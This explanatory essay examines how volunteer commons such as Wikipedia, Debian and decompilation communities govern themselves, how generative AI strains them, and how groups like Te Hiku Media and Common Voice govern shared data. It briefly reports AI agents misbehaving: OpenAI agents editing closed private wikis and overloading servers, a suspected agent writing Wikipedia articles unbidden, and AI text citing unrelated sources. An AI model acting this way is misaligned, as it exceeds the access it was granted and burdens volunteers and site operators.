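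The law recognises the volunteers' licences, but Ostrom's seventh principle, the right to organise, applies less fully to Debian, which can't hold property directly in most countries. Other organisations keep its money in trust but get no say in its technical decisions.

Two of Ostrom's principles are only half met. Use is far from proportional to contribution, since nearly all of Wikipedia's readers and Debian's users contribute nothing. This doesn't harm the articles or the code, but answering users' questions takes volunteers' time. Many people affected by the rules also can't help change them, since Debian's users can't vote unless they become developers and Linux has no general vote. If a community ran an AI system for ranking repairs under Debian's voting rules, the programmers could vote on the priorities but the tenants couldn't.

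Wikipedia editors can have disputes heard cheaply and locally, as Ostrom recommended, but often not quickly. A discussion can take a month and has a one in three chance of ending without a decision, so the same process would work poorly for deciding whose turn it is to use shared water.

### Shared designs for physical things

Some volunteers publish designs that people elsewhere can build. L'Atelier Paysan, a French cooperative, develops farm tools with farmers, publishes the plans and runs courses where farmers learn to weld their own tools. Farm Hack, which began among young farmers in the United States, collects similar designs online. Wind Empowerment is an international network of groups that build small wind turbines in local workshops, often for villages without a power grid. In Greece, the Libre Space Foundation helped build UPSat, a small satellite with open designs that went into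 orbit in 2017. Its volunteers also run ground stations that share the data they receive from satellites.

Copying a plan costs almost nothing, but the steel, the workshop and the training all cost money. Mistakes are also harder to correct than on Wikipedia. Benkler's condition that contributions must be easy to check and fit together is hard to meet when testing a new turbine blade means carving it, mounting it and waiting for a storm. Builders can still adapt the design without anyone's permission, for example to use the wood they have. Satellite builders have less freedom because they need a rocket that somebody else owns.

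Evidence about the reach of these projects is much weaker than for Wikipedia, where the software records nearly everything. Download counts don't show how many hoes, if any, farmers built from a plan, because farmers don't have to report what they build. Counting the machines still working after five years would be more informative, but it would require visiting the farms.

### Who does the work, and who governs

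A small minority does most of the work on Wikipedia. Sorin Matei and Brian Britt examined every edit from its first ten years (2001 to 2010). According to Purdue University's *Results of Wikipedia study may surprise* (2017), the most active 1 per cent produced about 80 per cent of the content. Vice gives 77 per cent for the same study, which covered 250 million edits. Matei compared the leaders to the front group in the Tour de France, because there is always such a group but its members change.

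Yun, Lee and Jeong (2016), in *Early onset of structural inequality in the formation of collaborative knowledge, Wikipedia*, found more lasting inequality among contributors. They analysed 863 Wikimedia Foundation projects from their beginnings to March 2016. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone contributes equally and 1 if one person does everything. It typically reached about 0.8 by a project's ten-thousandth edit and stayed high. At around the millionth edit, 58 per cent of the editors in the most active tenth remained in that group over the next 10,000 edits.

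The two findings are compatible, because the leaders can remain dominant as a group even if only 58 per cent of them stay. Yun and colleagues also found that current activity became somewhat more equal as projects grew, although lifetime totals did not. In their simulation, editors gradually lost interest but became more attached with every edit they made. These two effects alone produced similar inequality, even though no editor started out more talented or ambitious than the rest.

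The share of edits is only a rough guide to who governs Wikipedia, because someone can correct thousands of commas without gaining much power. Participation in debates over which articles to delete is a better measure. The researchers Mayfield and Black found that more than 160,000 people had taken part in these debates on English Wikipedia, but 1,218 of them, less than 1 per cent, had written over half the comments. They also found that long-serving editors had become more dominant over time.

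*Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) is the most direct test of who governs volunteer projects. It tests the sociologist Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that as organisations grow, a few early members monopolise power and their interests drift away from everyone else's. The study uses data from 2004 to April 2010 on 683 of the largest wikis hosted by Wikia, a company whose sites anyone could edit.

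As wikis grew, they became less likely to appoint new administrators. The odds of appointing one fell by 19 per cent for each log unit of growth in contributors (about 2.7-fold if the logarithm is natural). Existing administrators did more of the administrative work, after allowing for how much of it there was. They also reverted more edits by experienced contributors, after allowing for how much those contributors wrote. A 1 per cent increase in accounts was associated with an estimated 5 per cent increase in these reverts. This estimate can hold only for small changes, because if it compounded, a wiki that doubled in size would have about 30 times as many of these reverts.

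Together, the three results support Michels's law as a description of the average wiki. Each could have an innocent explanation on its own. For example, a wiki with enough administrators doesn't need more, and experienced editors sometimes write things that should be removed. But it is harder to explain all three results this way. Some wikis in the sample looked much more democratic than others, so oligarchy may be avoidable. Shaw and Hill left the reasons for these differences to later research.

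According to *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022), it is still unclear whether open-source software follows the same pattern. Debian, at least, has rules that work against it. It elects its leader every year, and each year up to two of the longest-serving members of its Technical Committee must step down if they have served at least three and a half years. They can't return for 12 months.

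### How quality control drove newcomers away

An established group keeps control more easily if few newcomers stay long enough to challenge it. English Wikipedia grew exponentially from 2004 to 2007, and then its number of active editors began to fall. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues argue in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013) that the methods volunteers adopted to cope with the growth helped cause the decline.

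Governance Across Borders' *Algorithmic bureaucracy as an explanation for Wikipedia's editor decline* (2013) reports that the study found the proportion of desirable newcomers unchanged since 2006, which counts against the explanation that later newcomers were worse. Other editors rejected more of these newcomers' contributions, and those whose work was rejected tended to leave. Software let reviewers reject edits quickly and bypass the usual process for resolving disagreements. The written rules had also become harder to change, especially for newcomers. The engineer with the dam could in principle propose a better rule about sources, but she would probably have given up by then.

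*Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (Warncke-Wang et al., 2023) reports that a later study of 740 Wikia wikis found similar patterns and explanations. This makes a cause specific to Wikipedia less likely, but doesn't rule out causes that affect any ageing wiki, such as running out of easy subjects.

Wikipedia has tried many ways to keep newcomers, with mixed results. Warncke-Wang and colleagues tested a homepage with suggested tasks for newcomers in 27 language editions. Among 244,060 people, the homepage slightly raised the share who made a first edit but not the share who stayed. A purely symbolic award worked better on German Wikipedia, where it raised the share of newcomers active the following month from 35 to 42 per cent.

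English Wikipedia assigns every newcomer a volunteer mentor. Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026), in *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?*, studied the first questions that 34,073 newcomers sent to their mentors between 2021 and 2026. About a quarter of the questions never got a reply. The researchers matched newcomers who got a reply with similar newcomers who didn't, using 164 characteristics such as their earlier edits. Over the next fortnight, 22 per cent of those who got a reply edited an article, compared with an estimated 20 per cent of those who didn't.

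The effect is small, and it roughly halves when the researchers start timing both groups at the same moment. It also depends on what the newcomer asked. Replies to questions about rules raised the share who edited by 3.4 percentage points, while replies to people who didn't know what to work on made no detectable difference. Mentors seem to help most when a newcomer has already chosen a task and got stuck.

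### The projects that nobody hears about

Linux and Wikipedia succeeded, and studying only successes makes volunteer production look more reliable than it is. Most open-source projects are abandoned, and hardly anyone notices. For *Internet Success* (2012), Charles Schweik and Robert English used a framework developed for environmental commons to study projects on SourceForge, then the largest website for hosting open-source software. Garrido-Merchán treats the book as the large-scale empirical counterpart to Benkler's theory because it examines what separates successful projects from abandoned ones.

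Schweik and English distinguished projects that stopped before releasing anything from those that released something useful but then failed to keep going. Many projects that have not yet released anything have only one or two developers, so their progress depends largely on whether the founder works hard and has clear goals. A voting system is of little use to such small teams. Benkler was right that very large groups need only a little work from each member, but most projects never attract a large group.

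### Leaving with a copy

Contributors who can't outvote a leader can still fork the project, which means copying it and continuing under different management. Free licences allow anyone to do this. In 2002, when Wikipedia's managers were considering advertising, a group of Spanish editors copied the Spanish articles and started their own encyclopedia. Wikipedia has stayed free of advertising, though the fork may not be the reason. The Spanish Wikipedia later outgrew the copy.

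A fork is most threatening when many contributors are ready to leave together. Torvalds can refuse any change, but if he refused enough good ones, the maintainers could take the code and appoint somebody else to merge their work. This gives him a reason to listen to them even if nobody ever forks the kernel. A single unhappy programmer has the same legal right but much less influence, because she would have to maintain her copy alone.

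Forking a project takes less effort if the new group can keep using most of the original project's work. In 2014 some Debian users and developers objected to systemd, a program that starts and manages other software. They founded Devuan, which removes systemd but takes most of its other programs from Debian unchanged. This allows a few people to maintain Devuan, though they still depend on Debian.

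Dissenters on English Wikipedia could copy all the articles but not the readers, the name, the administrators or the prominent place in search results. Without readers, few people would notice errors or become editors, and the copy would immediately start to go out of date. A forked AI model also goes out of date if only the original developer can afford to train the next version.

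## What AI does to volunteer projects

Benkler argued that volunteers can build something together only if checking and combining their contributions takes little effort. Generative AI has made contributions much easier to produce, but checking them still takes people's time. AI companies also copy what volunteers publish and use it to answer questions, so fewer people visit the projects and see their appeals for money and help.

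### Quick to write, slow to check

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to expand the Wikipedia article on a dam, then pastes in the resulting six paragraphs with twelve footnotes. This takes two minutes. An editor checking the new text has to find each source and read enough of it to see whether it supports the sentence. If each footnote takes ten minutes, checking them all takes two hours.

Wikipedia editors used to judge contributions quickly by how well the contributor wrote and seemed to know the subject. In *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Sage Ross, a longtime editor who works for the American charity Wiki Education, explains that AI text is too plausible for these signals to help. Ross finds that current models can state accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to match a particular claim to a particular source, which is also what takes editors longest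 to check. For example, an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* once included AI-written text that cited real works in German and French. Yam News (2026) reports that neither was relevant and that the French one was about a different organism.

Wikipedia's essay on large language models (the systems behind chatbots) describes an "informal social contract" under which editors put effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. AI lets people break this contract with almost no effort, and many of them probably mean no harm. Researchers at Princeton University estimated that about 5 per cent of 3,000 English articles created in August 2024 were AI-written. Some of these promoted businesses or political interests, while others covered innocuous topics.

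AI text also reaches Wikipedia through its sources, so an article written entirely by a person can still rely on an AI-generated account of events. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 Wikipedia references lead to 2,187 French-language news sites that the news outlet Next had identified as largely AI-generated.

### New rules on Wikipedia

English Wikipedia's editors normally discuss a proposed deletion for about a week, but in August 2025 they agreed that an administrator could delete some AI-generated articles at once. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports that they did this because people could generate bogus articles much faster than editors could remove them. The rule covers clear cases, such as an article that still contains a chatbot's opening words to its user. Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder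 of the volunteer group WikiProject AI Cleanup, considered the rule a "band-aid" because less obvious cases still needed the full discussion.

In a vote that ended on 15 February 2026, German Wikipedia's editors banned AI-written text from articles and discussion pages by 208 votes to 108. According to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, several opponents argued that such a sweeping rule should need a two-thirds majority. The ban got 65.8 per cent, three votes short of that.

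A rule that Willison (2025) dates to 24 November 2025 told English Wikipedia editors only that they shouldn't use language models to generate new articles from scratch. In early March 2026, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited other pages. Lebleu proposed a stricter rule, which editors accepted on 20 March. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) quotes Lebleu's warning that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than any human editor.

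Maiberg's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* gives the count on English Wikipedia as 40 to 2. That is a small number of people to set a rule for such a large encyclopedia, and far fewer than the 800 who joined the strike pledge two months later. Any editor could have joined the discussion, but most probably never knew about it.

| | German Wikipedia | English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written article text | Banned | Banned |
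| Help with an editor's own writing | Spelling and grammar only | Small refinements, if the editor reviews them and the model adds no content |
| Translation from another edition | Allowed if the editor checks it fully | Allowed under a separate set of rules |
| Evidence needed for penalties | Very clear evidence; no block in case of doubt | More than a writing style that resembles AI |

English Wikipedia makes an exception for refinements, but Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models warns that a model may go beyond the request and change a sentence until its source no longer supports it. German Wikipedia's rules also let editors use AI for research if they evaluate the results themselves, but recognisably AI-generated texts can't serve as sources. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* notes that Spanish Wikipedia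 also bans creating or expanding articles with AI, without the same allowances for editing and translation.

The Wikimedia Foundation is keener on AI than these editors are. Its strategy for 2025 to 2028 promotes AI as a tool for research, finding errors and fighting vandalism. In June 2025 the foundation began testing AI-written article summaries, but it halted the rollout that month after editors objected.

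Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder and a member of the foundation's board, agrees with the editors that people, not AI, should write the articles. He acknowledges that newer models invent fewer facts but still calls the problem "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). He would rather use AI agents to alert editors to obscure news they might miss. Other projects, such as Community Notes on the social network X, let AI write drafts for people to judge.

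### Enforcing the bans

More than 200 volunteers have registered with AI Cleanup. They look for suspicious phrases, check whether the sources support the text, and then look through other recent edits by the person who added it. The group's guide advises them to talk to that person first. If the problem is too large for one volunteer, she can report it on a public noticeboard.

Software does some of the searching for AI-generated material on English Wikipedia. Since December 2025 a filter has flagged edits that may contain AI text, and since September 2026 another has flagged citations that may come from a chatbot. The site now also warns people who paste in text containing a chatbot's hidden metadata, and Wikipedia's other language editions got this warning on 8 October 2026.

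None of these tools can settle a case alone. Suppose 500 of 10,000 new articles are AI-written, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the human-written ones. It will flag 450 AI articles and 95 human ones, so about one in six flagged articles will be human-written. Some detectors do better. When Wiki Education ran years of its students' work through one made by Pangram Labs, the detector flagged nothing written before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. But some later flags came from AI text that was already in the articles the students were editing.

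On English Wikipedia, even a very high AI-detector score is not enough for speedy deletion. This protects innocent editors, but somebody still has to check the sources. German critics of the ban called it unenforceable because AI text can't be detected reliably. Someone who rewrites AI text carefully and checks every footnote will indeed rarely get caught, but that person also does the least harm. The ban is more useful against careless contributors, because reviewers with clear evidence of AI use can reject a whole passage without finding every error in it.

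Strict enforcement can drive away good newcomers. Halfaker and colleagues found that fast, impersonal rejection had this effect on Wikipedia after 2007. The same could now happen to newcomers whose natural style resembles a chatbot's.

### The curl bug bounty

A small group of developers maintains curl, a free program for transferring data. Until January 2026, the project paid bug bounties to people who reported security holes. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that 7 submissions once arrived within 16 hours, and 20 in the first weeks of the year. Even a few reports are a burden, because the developers can't safely ignore a report of a serious hole and each one may take hours to rule out.

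According to LWN, a Linux news site, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, first tried milder measures. He made people declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public helped a little. In the end he stopped paying for reports.

Ostrom's graduated penalties depend on knowing who broke the rules and on the offender having something to lose. A fisherman with a bad reputation in his village can't return under a new identity. An online project could require proof of identity or a deposit, but either would also deter honest strangers, who may be the ones who find the most serious flaws.

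AI also helps curl. According to Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg can point to over a hundred useful AI-assisted reports that led to fixes. A general ban on AI would have excluded those reports. Ending the bounty removed the reward for sending in nonsense, but also the reward for careful work.

### Fewer readers and more bots

For many years, search engines such as Google sent readers to Wikipedia in return for the articles its editors wrote, and some of those readers donated money or became editors. Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026), in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, point out that nobody had negotiated this exchange, so Wikipedia had no agreement to enforce when Google sent fewer readers.

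The exchange began to weaken in 2012, when Google started showing material from Wikipedia directly in its search results. AI-written answers give readers even less reason to click through. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of Wikipedia's human traffic that came from search fell from 48 to 36 per cent. Human page views fell by 8 per cent in 2025 and by an average of 11.7 per cent in the first five months of 2026. They reached 12.4 billion in May 2026, the lowest monthly figure since the Wikimedia Foundation began collecting this data in 2015. The foundation blames social media as well as AI, and Tarkowski and Valdelli think Wikipedia has also lost younger people by sticking to text while they moved to video.

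Bots make up about 35 per cent of Wikimedia's traffic but 65 per cent of the traffic that is most expensive to serve. Wikimedia stores copies of popular pages, so a thousand people reading about a football final cost it very little. A bot that copies the whole site also requests thousands of pages that hardly anyone reads, which the servers have to fetch individually. The bandwidth used for downloads has grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, mostly because bots collect images and other files from Wikimedia Commons, a library of free media.

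TechSpot's *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis* reports on an investigation that Wikimedia published in October 2026. The investigation found that OpenAI's agents had edited wikis closed to the public, apparently to fetch data or coordinate with one another. The agents also made millions of requests, which probably disrupted Wikimedia's servers in May. The foundation wants AI companies to at least make their agents easy to identify, so that website owners can choose how to deal with them.

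### Charging AI companies

Wikipedia's licence lets companies reuse its articles commercially if they give credit, and a community that wanted to restrict AI training would need a different licence. Wikimedia can still charge for convenient, reliable access to large amounts of data, and has done so since 2021 through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. Google was the first customer, and Microsoft, Meta and Amazon now pay too.

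Khattar and Kostakis (2026), in *Mining the commons*, find these deals "uncomfortably close to enclosure", the process by which landowners once fenced off common land. They would impose a levy on heavy users, but they worry that a few companies may pay most of the money under terms that volunteers can't see or influence. A company that paid a third of the foundation's budget, for example, could threaten to leave if it disliked a decision. They propose capping each customer's share of the budget and reserving some of the income for smaller language editions and contributors.

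Wales sounds less alarmed. InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026) reports that in the interview he called the fall in human traffic significant but not catastrophic, since Wikipedia relies on donations and doesn't depend directly on traffic. But people see its appeals for donations when they visit, so a long decline could still reduce its income. Wales also said Wikipedia was starting to block bots that behave badly.

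### The paradox of reuse

A company that reuses volunteers' work may end up harming its own product. Researchers call this the paradox of reuse, and the argument has four steps:

1. A company answers people's questions with material from a volunteer project.
2. People who get their answers there stop visiting the project.
3. The project attracts fewer donors and contributors, so its material goes out of date.
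4. The company's answers get worse, because they depend on that material.

In *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, Vincent and Pham trace the problem to about 2015, when Google's answer boxes drew on Wikipedia without crediting it. Adding links back to Wikipedia largely solved the problem for search. The first chatbots had no links, and people often don't click the ones in newer chatbots.

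Wikipedia's falling readership supports the first two steps. The best evidence for the third comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. By late 2025 it was receiving about 78 per cent fewer questions than a year earlier. The drop is too sudden to blame only on slow causes such as unfriendly moderation.

For Wikipedia, the third step is still a conjecture. Tarkowski and Valdelli are worried about AI's effects, but they list a fall in editor activity among the "more hypothetical" ones. The number of active editors on English Wikipedia began to fall after 2007, 15 years before ChatGPT, so a low number today would not by itself show that AI was responsible. A better test would be whether the number fell faster after 2022, and whether it fell most on subjects where chatbots answer well.

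The fourth step hasn't happened, since AI models have kept improving while these sites have lost visitors. Vincent and Pham accept this and revise the argument. People who fixed a difficult fault with help from Stack Overflow used to leave behind a question and answer that anyone could read. If they use an AI coding agent instead, the record may go to the company that runs the agent, which can train its next model on it. Other people still benefit, but only by using that model.

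Vincent and Pham call this a "quasi-enclosure", in which the public gets cheap access to knowledge that companies hold, but the companies can raise the price or cut people off whenever they like. They concede that the new arrangement is probably more useful to more people than the old one. They also suspect that people are now putting more effort into making knowledge, though they base this on how many products people seem to be building with AI. Their remedies include returning more of the data to the public and funding public computers to run models.

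### Is the digital commons in decline?

*The Decline of the Digital Commons* (Stalder, 2026) traces the idea of a digital commons to the late 1990s. Supporters expected the commons to strengthen communities and make society fairer, but they were divided politically, with some wanting to renew the market and others to replace it. Stalder argues that this ambiguity let digital capitalism absorb much of the commons during the 2010s, though people went on sharing and making things together. He thinks the commercial spread of AI now threatens many of those everyday practices as well.

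Wikipedia fits the older part of this story better than the newer part. Companies have built profitable products on its articles for years, but Halfaker and colleagues blamed its loss of editors partly on the community's own quality control. Wikipedia's response to AI also looks like that of a working commons in Ostrom's sense, with members debating a rule, adopting it and enforcing it themselves. Stack Overflow has suffered much more, but a company owns it, so its users never had the same power over its rules. The clearest example of Stalder's claim about AI is a much smaller community of video game hobbyists.

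### How decomp.dev lost its community

Companies sell video games as machine code, which computers can run but people can hardly read. Hobbyists "decompile" a game by writing source code that produces the same program. With that code they can move an old game to a new machine, modify it, or look for faults that let players finish it faster. A moderately large game used to take several people years. The website decomp.dev hosted tools for this work and displayed each project's progress, which kept volunteers motivated when decompiling even a fraction of a per cent of a game took real effort.

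On 15 October 2026 the administrator of a video game reverse engineering community, who uses the name Encounter, announced that it was shutting down. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes Encounter's view that "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken". Recent AI models had made it easy to do work that once required people with different skills to cooperate. Some users ran the models mainly to raise a project's completion percentage, turning decompilation into what Encounter called "a hollow numbers game". Others used AI to complete half-finished projects and rushed out barely working versions of the games, which Encounter called "hostile forks".

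A fork used to be a serious threat to a project only when many contributors were ready to leave together. Now one outsider with an AI subscription can copy years of work and finish it alone, without persuading any of the people who did it. The original group loses its audience, and contributors who leave no longer need each other's help.

Bad contributions only partly explain what happened. Volunteers who decompile programs can automatically compare their result with the original, so they can check AI's work much more easily than Wikipedia's editors can. Encounter also accepts that AI can speed up decompilation significantly if people guide it and review the code. But the difficulty of the work had helped bring these volunteers together. Benkler thought motivation would stop being much of an obstacle once a job was divided among enough people, but he didn't consider what would happen if a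 machine could do most of the job.

Decomp.dev has disabled its public index but will keep records of existing projects, according to Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* (2026). McClure's *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (2026) reports that some other decompilation communities have given up too. Meanwhile, the number of decompiled games is growing faster than ever.

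## Holding data in common

Wikipedia's editors decide who may write the encyclopedia but not who may train a model on it, because its licence lets anyone copy the text. Other communities hold voice recordings or medical records that they want to share with only some users. They need rules on who can admit a user, who can refuse one and who can change the terms.

### Four ways to share data

In a data trust, people place their data in the care of a trustee, who has a legal duty to manage it in their interests. *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* outlines one for the records that British family doctors keep, with a charity as the trust. A patient could contribute her records without joining the charity, and a doctor could join without contributing any. The charity could exclude drug companies from membership, but the article suggests it might be more productive to admit them for a fee,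 with a separate class of vote.

In a data cooperative, the people whose data it holds own the organisation and vote on how it runs. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, stores its users' health data on an encrypted platform. According to MIDATA's *My Data*, a research group needs approval from an ethics board that the members elect, and then consent from each person whose data it would use. A majority therefore can't release the data of someone who objects. Anyone living in Switzerland can apply to join, and members vote on the articles of association, the directors and the auditors, according to MIDATA's *Become a member*.

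A cooperative can also negotiate for people who could otherwise only accept or refuse the terms they are given. *The Data Governance Act and the EU's move towards facilitating data sharing* notes that patients often lack the expertise to judge how an institution will use their data. The European Union's proposed law therefore described cooperatives as bodies that could negotiate the conditions before their members consented.

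Under a community licence, an organisation keeps the data and sets its own conditions for any use. This needs no new legal body, but contributors have only as much say as the organisation gives them.

Federated learning is a method for training a shared model on data that stays with its holders. Suppose three clinics hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patient records. A coordinator sends each clinic the same model, and each clinic trains it on its own records and sends back only the changes to the weights. If one weight started at 0.50 and is now 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 at the three clinics, the coordinator averages these values in proportion to the number of records, gets 0.45, and sends out the updated model for another round. The records never leave the clinics, although an attacker can sometimes work out details of them from the changes. Averaging this way also gives the largest clinic 60 per cent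 of the influence on the result, whether or not the clinics agreed to that.

| Form | Who can admit or refuse a user | Who can change the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Data trust | The trustee | The trustee, within the purposes that the founders set |
| Data cooperative | In MIDATA, the ethics board and then each person for her own data | The members, at a general assembly |
| Community licence | The organisation that holds the data | The same organisation |
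| Federated learning | Each data holder, for its own data | The coordinator, unless a contract gives the holders a vote |

Members of a cooperative who have a vote don't always take part in its decisions. READ-COOP is a cooperative whose software, Transkribus, reads historical handwriting. According to *The artificial intelligence cooperative*, about 42 per cent of READ-COOP's members attend the annual meeting on average, and about 25 per cent attend the monthly ones. In the article's survey of 34 members, only 53 per cent felt very informed about the cooperative's role, even though this group was unusually committed, since most of them had been to both kinds of meeting.

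### Te Hiku Media's recordings

Te Hiku Media is a radio station and technology organisation in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand. It belongs collectively to five iwi, or Māori tribes. Since 1990 it has built an archive of people speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language, including many native-speaking elders. Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) recounts that staff digitised thousands of hours of this audio and began to transcribe it by hand. The work was so slow that in 2018 they set out to teach computers the language.

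A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with the exact words spoken. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* describes how Te Hiku first explained its purpose to elders and asked them to come in and read phrases aloud. The elders alone couldn't supply enough speech, so the station ran a public campaign. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, which came to more than 300 hours of speech. In *Indigenous ASR*, Mahelona and Jones (2020) credit this campaign with making possible the first automatic recogniser for te reo.

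Te Hiku collected the recordings under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after a Māori word that roughly means guardianship. Te Hiku holds the data as its guardian rather than its owner, manages it by Māori custom, and must return any benefit to the people the data came from. It doesn't publish the recordings, so anyone who wants them has to ask. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that the licence also bars people from using Te Hiku's tools for discrimination or surveillance. Under Te Hiku Media's terms for its transcription service, people who use it on their own recordings remain the guardians of that data and decide whether Te Hiku may use it to improve its tools.

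Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* explains why the organisation does not make everything open. Most Māori and other indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open tools, so others would profit first, which Te Hiku regards as a new form of colonisation.

Contributors decide whether to hand over a recording, but have little formal power afterwards. Te Hiku's pronunciation app, for example, keeps recordings on the user's phone unless the user shares them. Te Hiku Media then becomes the guardian of the recordings and the scores the app gave them. It decides who else may use them, and it can revise the licence, which it calls a work in progress. Trustees represent the five iwi, but the people who read the phrases don't vote on requests to use the data. In this respect the arrangement is closer to a trust than to a cooperative. An assembly like MIDATA's would be hard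 to hold in person, because 84 per cent of the iwi's members live outside the Far North.

### A better score and a worse model

Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that the recogniser's word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per 100 words spoken, fell from 27 to 10 per cent. Over the same period the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and the team moved to a newer type of model, so it is hard to say how much the extra data contributed. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) gives an accuracy of 92 per cent for te reo and 82 per cent for speech that mixes it with English.

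Leoni and her co-authors, who all work at Te Hiku, also describe a model they held back. It had a lower error rate than its predecessor and was better at following conversations between several speakers. But many native speakers in the north pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like *hakarongo*. Earlier models had spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes turned *whakamua* (forward) into *haka mua*, which is gibberish.

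Two or three language specialists check each model alongside the engineers, and Te Hiku doesn't release one until they think it is ready. They could have accepted another new fault, a confusion between two small words that were both grammatical, but they refused to accept a model that couldn't recognise the speech of the people it was for. The engineers suspected that 930 extra hours of English had caused the model to take an "h" sound literally. They added about 90 hours of speech with more regional variation and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages, which fixed the speech fault and lowered the error rate further.

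The specialists had the skill to notice problems the score didn't show, the time to look for them and the power to stop the release. That is most of what meaningful involvement requires. It worked because Te Hiku employed them and controlled the model as well as the data. If Te Hiku had only licensed its recordings to a large company, its specialists could have complained about *haka mua* but not delayed the launch.

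Te Hiku also has to accept other people's terms. In 2024 a collaboration with RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, gave it access to old recordings on several conditions. Nobody could make money from the access, and any reuse had to stay within the parties' agreement. The conditions also required a review of how well the tools handled dialect and names that have gone out of use.

Others are copying the approach. Karaitiana Taiuru has proposed five more Māori data licences based on Te Hiku's. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist, wants three iwi, not his university, to be the guardians of a new Māori text-to-speech model. A local company has donated the hosting and computing power to run it, but only for a year.

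### Common Voice gives its recordings away

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, took the opposite approach with Common Voice. Volunteers read sentences aloud, and other volunteers vote on whether each recording matches its text. Mozilla then publishes the recordings under CC0, a legal notice that gives up copyright altogether, so any company can train on them without asking, paying or giving credit. The collection held 38,932 hours in 289 languages, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* (2025).

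The English part of Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) contains recordings from 99,724 people. Some accents depend on very few of them. For example, 267 speakers made all 68,091 recordings listed as Scottish.

People who download the English recordings may not try to identify the speakers or republish the files, although CC0 itself does not impose these restrictions. Since Mozilla has given up copyright, it probably has to rely on the agreement that people accept when they download, and someone who gets a copy elsewhere has not accepted it.

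Openness has clear advantages for a language community without its own engineers. Volunteers recorded almost 4,000 hours of Kinyarwanda, Kiswahili and Luganda for Common Voice, and developers used the recordings to build speech models. Te Hiku, by contrast, needed public grants and a technical team. It also benefited from openness, because it built its first speech recogniser with DeepSpeech, free software from Mozilla.

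Some Common Voice communities wanted more control than CC0 allowed. In *Exciting news! Mozilla Data Collective* (2025), Mozilla Common Voice announced a sister platform that would offer other licences. One of them, the Nwulite Obodo licence, places more requirements on users in rich countries than on those in developing ones. The recordings already published stay under CC0.

In May 2026 the Mozilla Foundation (2026) turned the new platform into a separate British company, which then hosted over 600 datasets from more than 190 organisations. Uploaders can now require people to get their approval before downloading a dataset. Soon they will also be able to charge for downloads, keeping the whole fee while the buyer pays the platform another 5 per cent. The people whose voices are in the data have a say in these decisions only if the organisation that uploads it gives them one.

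### Principles for people who hold data

Open Future, a European think tank, has tried to set common standards for datasets as different as these. Tarkowski and Warso (2024), in *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, propose six principles:

1. Share as much as possible and restrict only what needs protection. In Finland, researchers with a permit can study health data in aggregated form inside a secure computer system.
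2. Document where the data came from and how people selected and labelled it.
3. Respect the decisions of the people whose data or creative work is involved. Someone might agree to one use and refuse another.
4. Protect the commons, for example by paying data workers fairly and getting companies that profit from the data to give something back.
5. Keep the quality high by checking for bias and illegal material, and by separating human work from AI output.
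6. Put a trusted institution in charge and involve the community in its decisions.

The first and third principles can conflict, since every refusal leaves less to share. Tarkowski and Warso don't treat refusal as absolute and mention research as a possible exception. MIDATA's members, however, can refuse researchers too.

The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance adopted, start from the rights of a people. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles complement the older FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A well-documented archive of te reo on a public website could satisfy FAIR completely but fall short of CARE if Māori had no control over its use and other people got the benefit.

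### Why it is hard to take data back

During training, each recording slightly changes a huge number of the model's weights, and each weight reflects thousands of recordings. If one of Te Hiku's 2,500 volunteers changed her mind, staff could delete her sound files the same day, but the recogniser's weights would still reflect them. The sure way to remove her influence is to train the model again without her recordings. Engineers are developing "unlearning" methods that need less computation, but it is hard to prove that these remove all of a recording's influence. The Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction*, a summary of a webinar on community speech data, concludes that individuals have no realistic way to remove their data from models.

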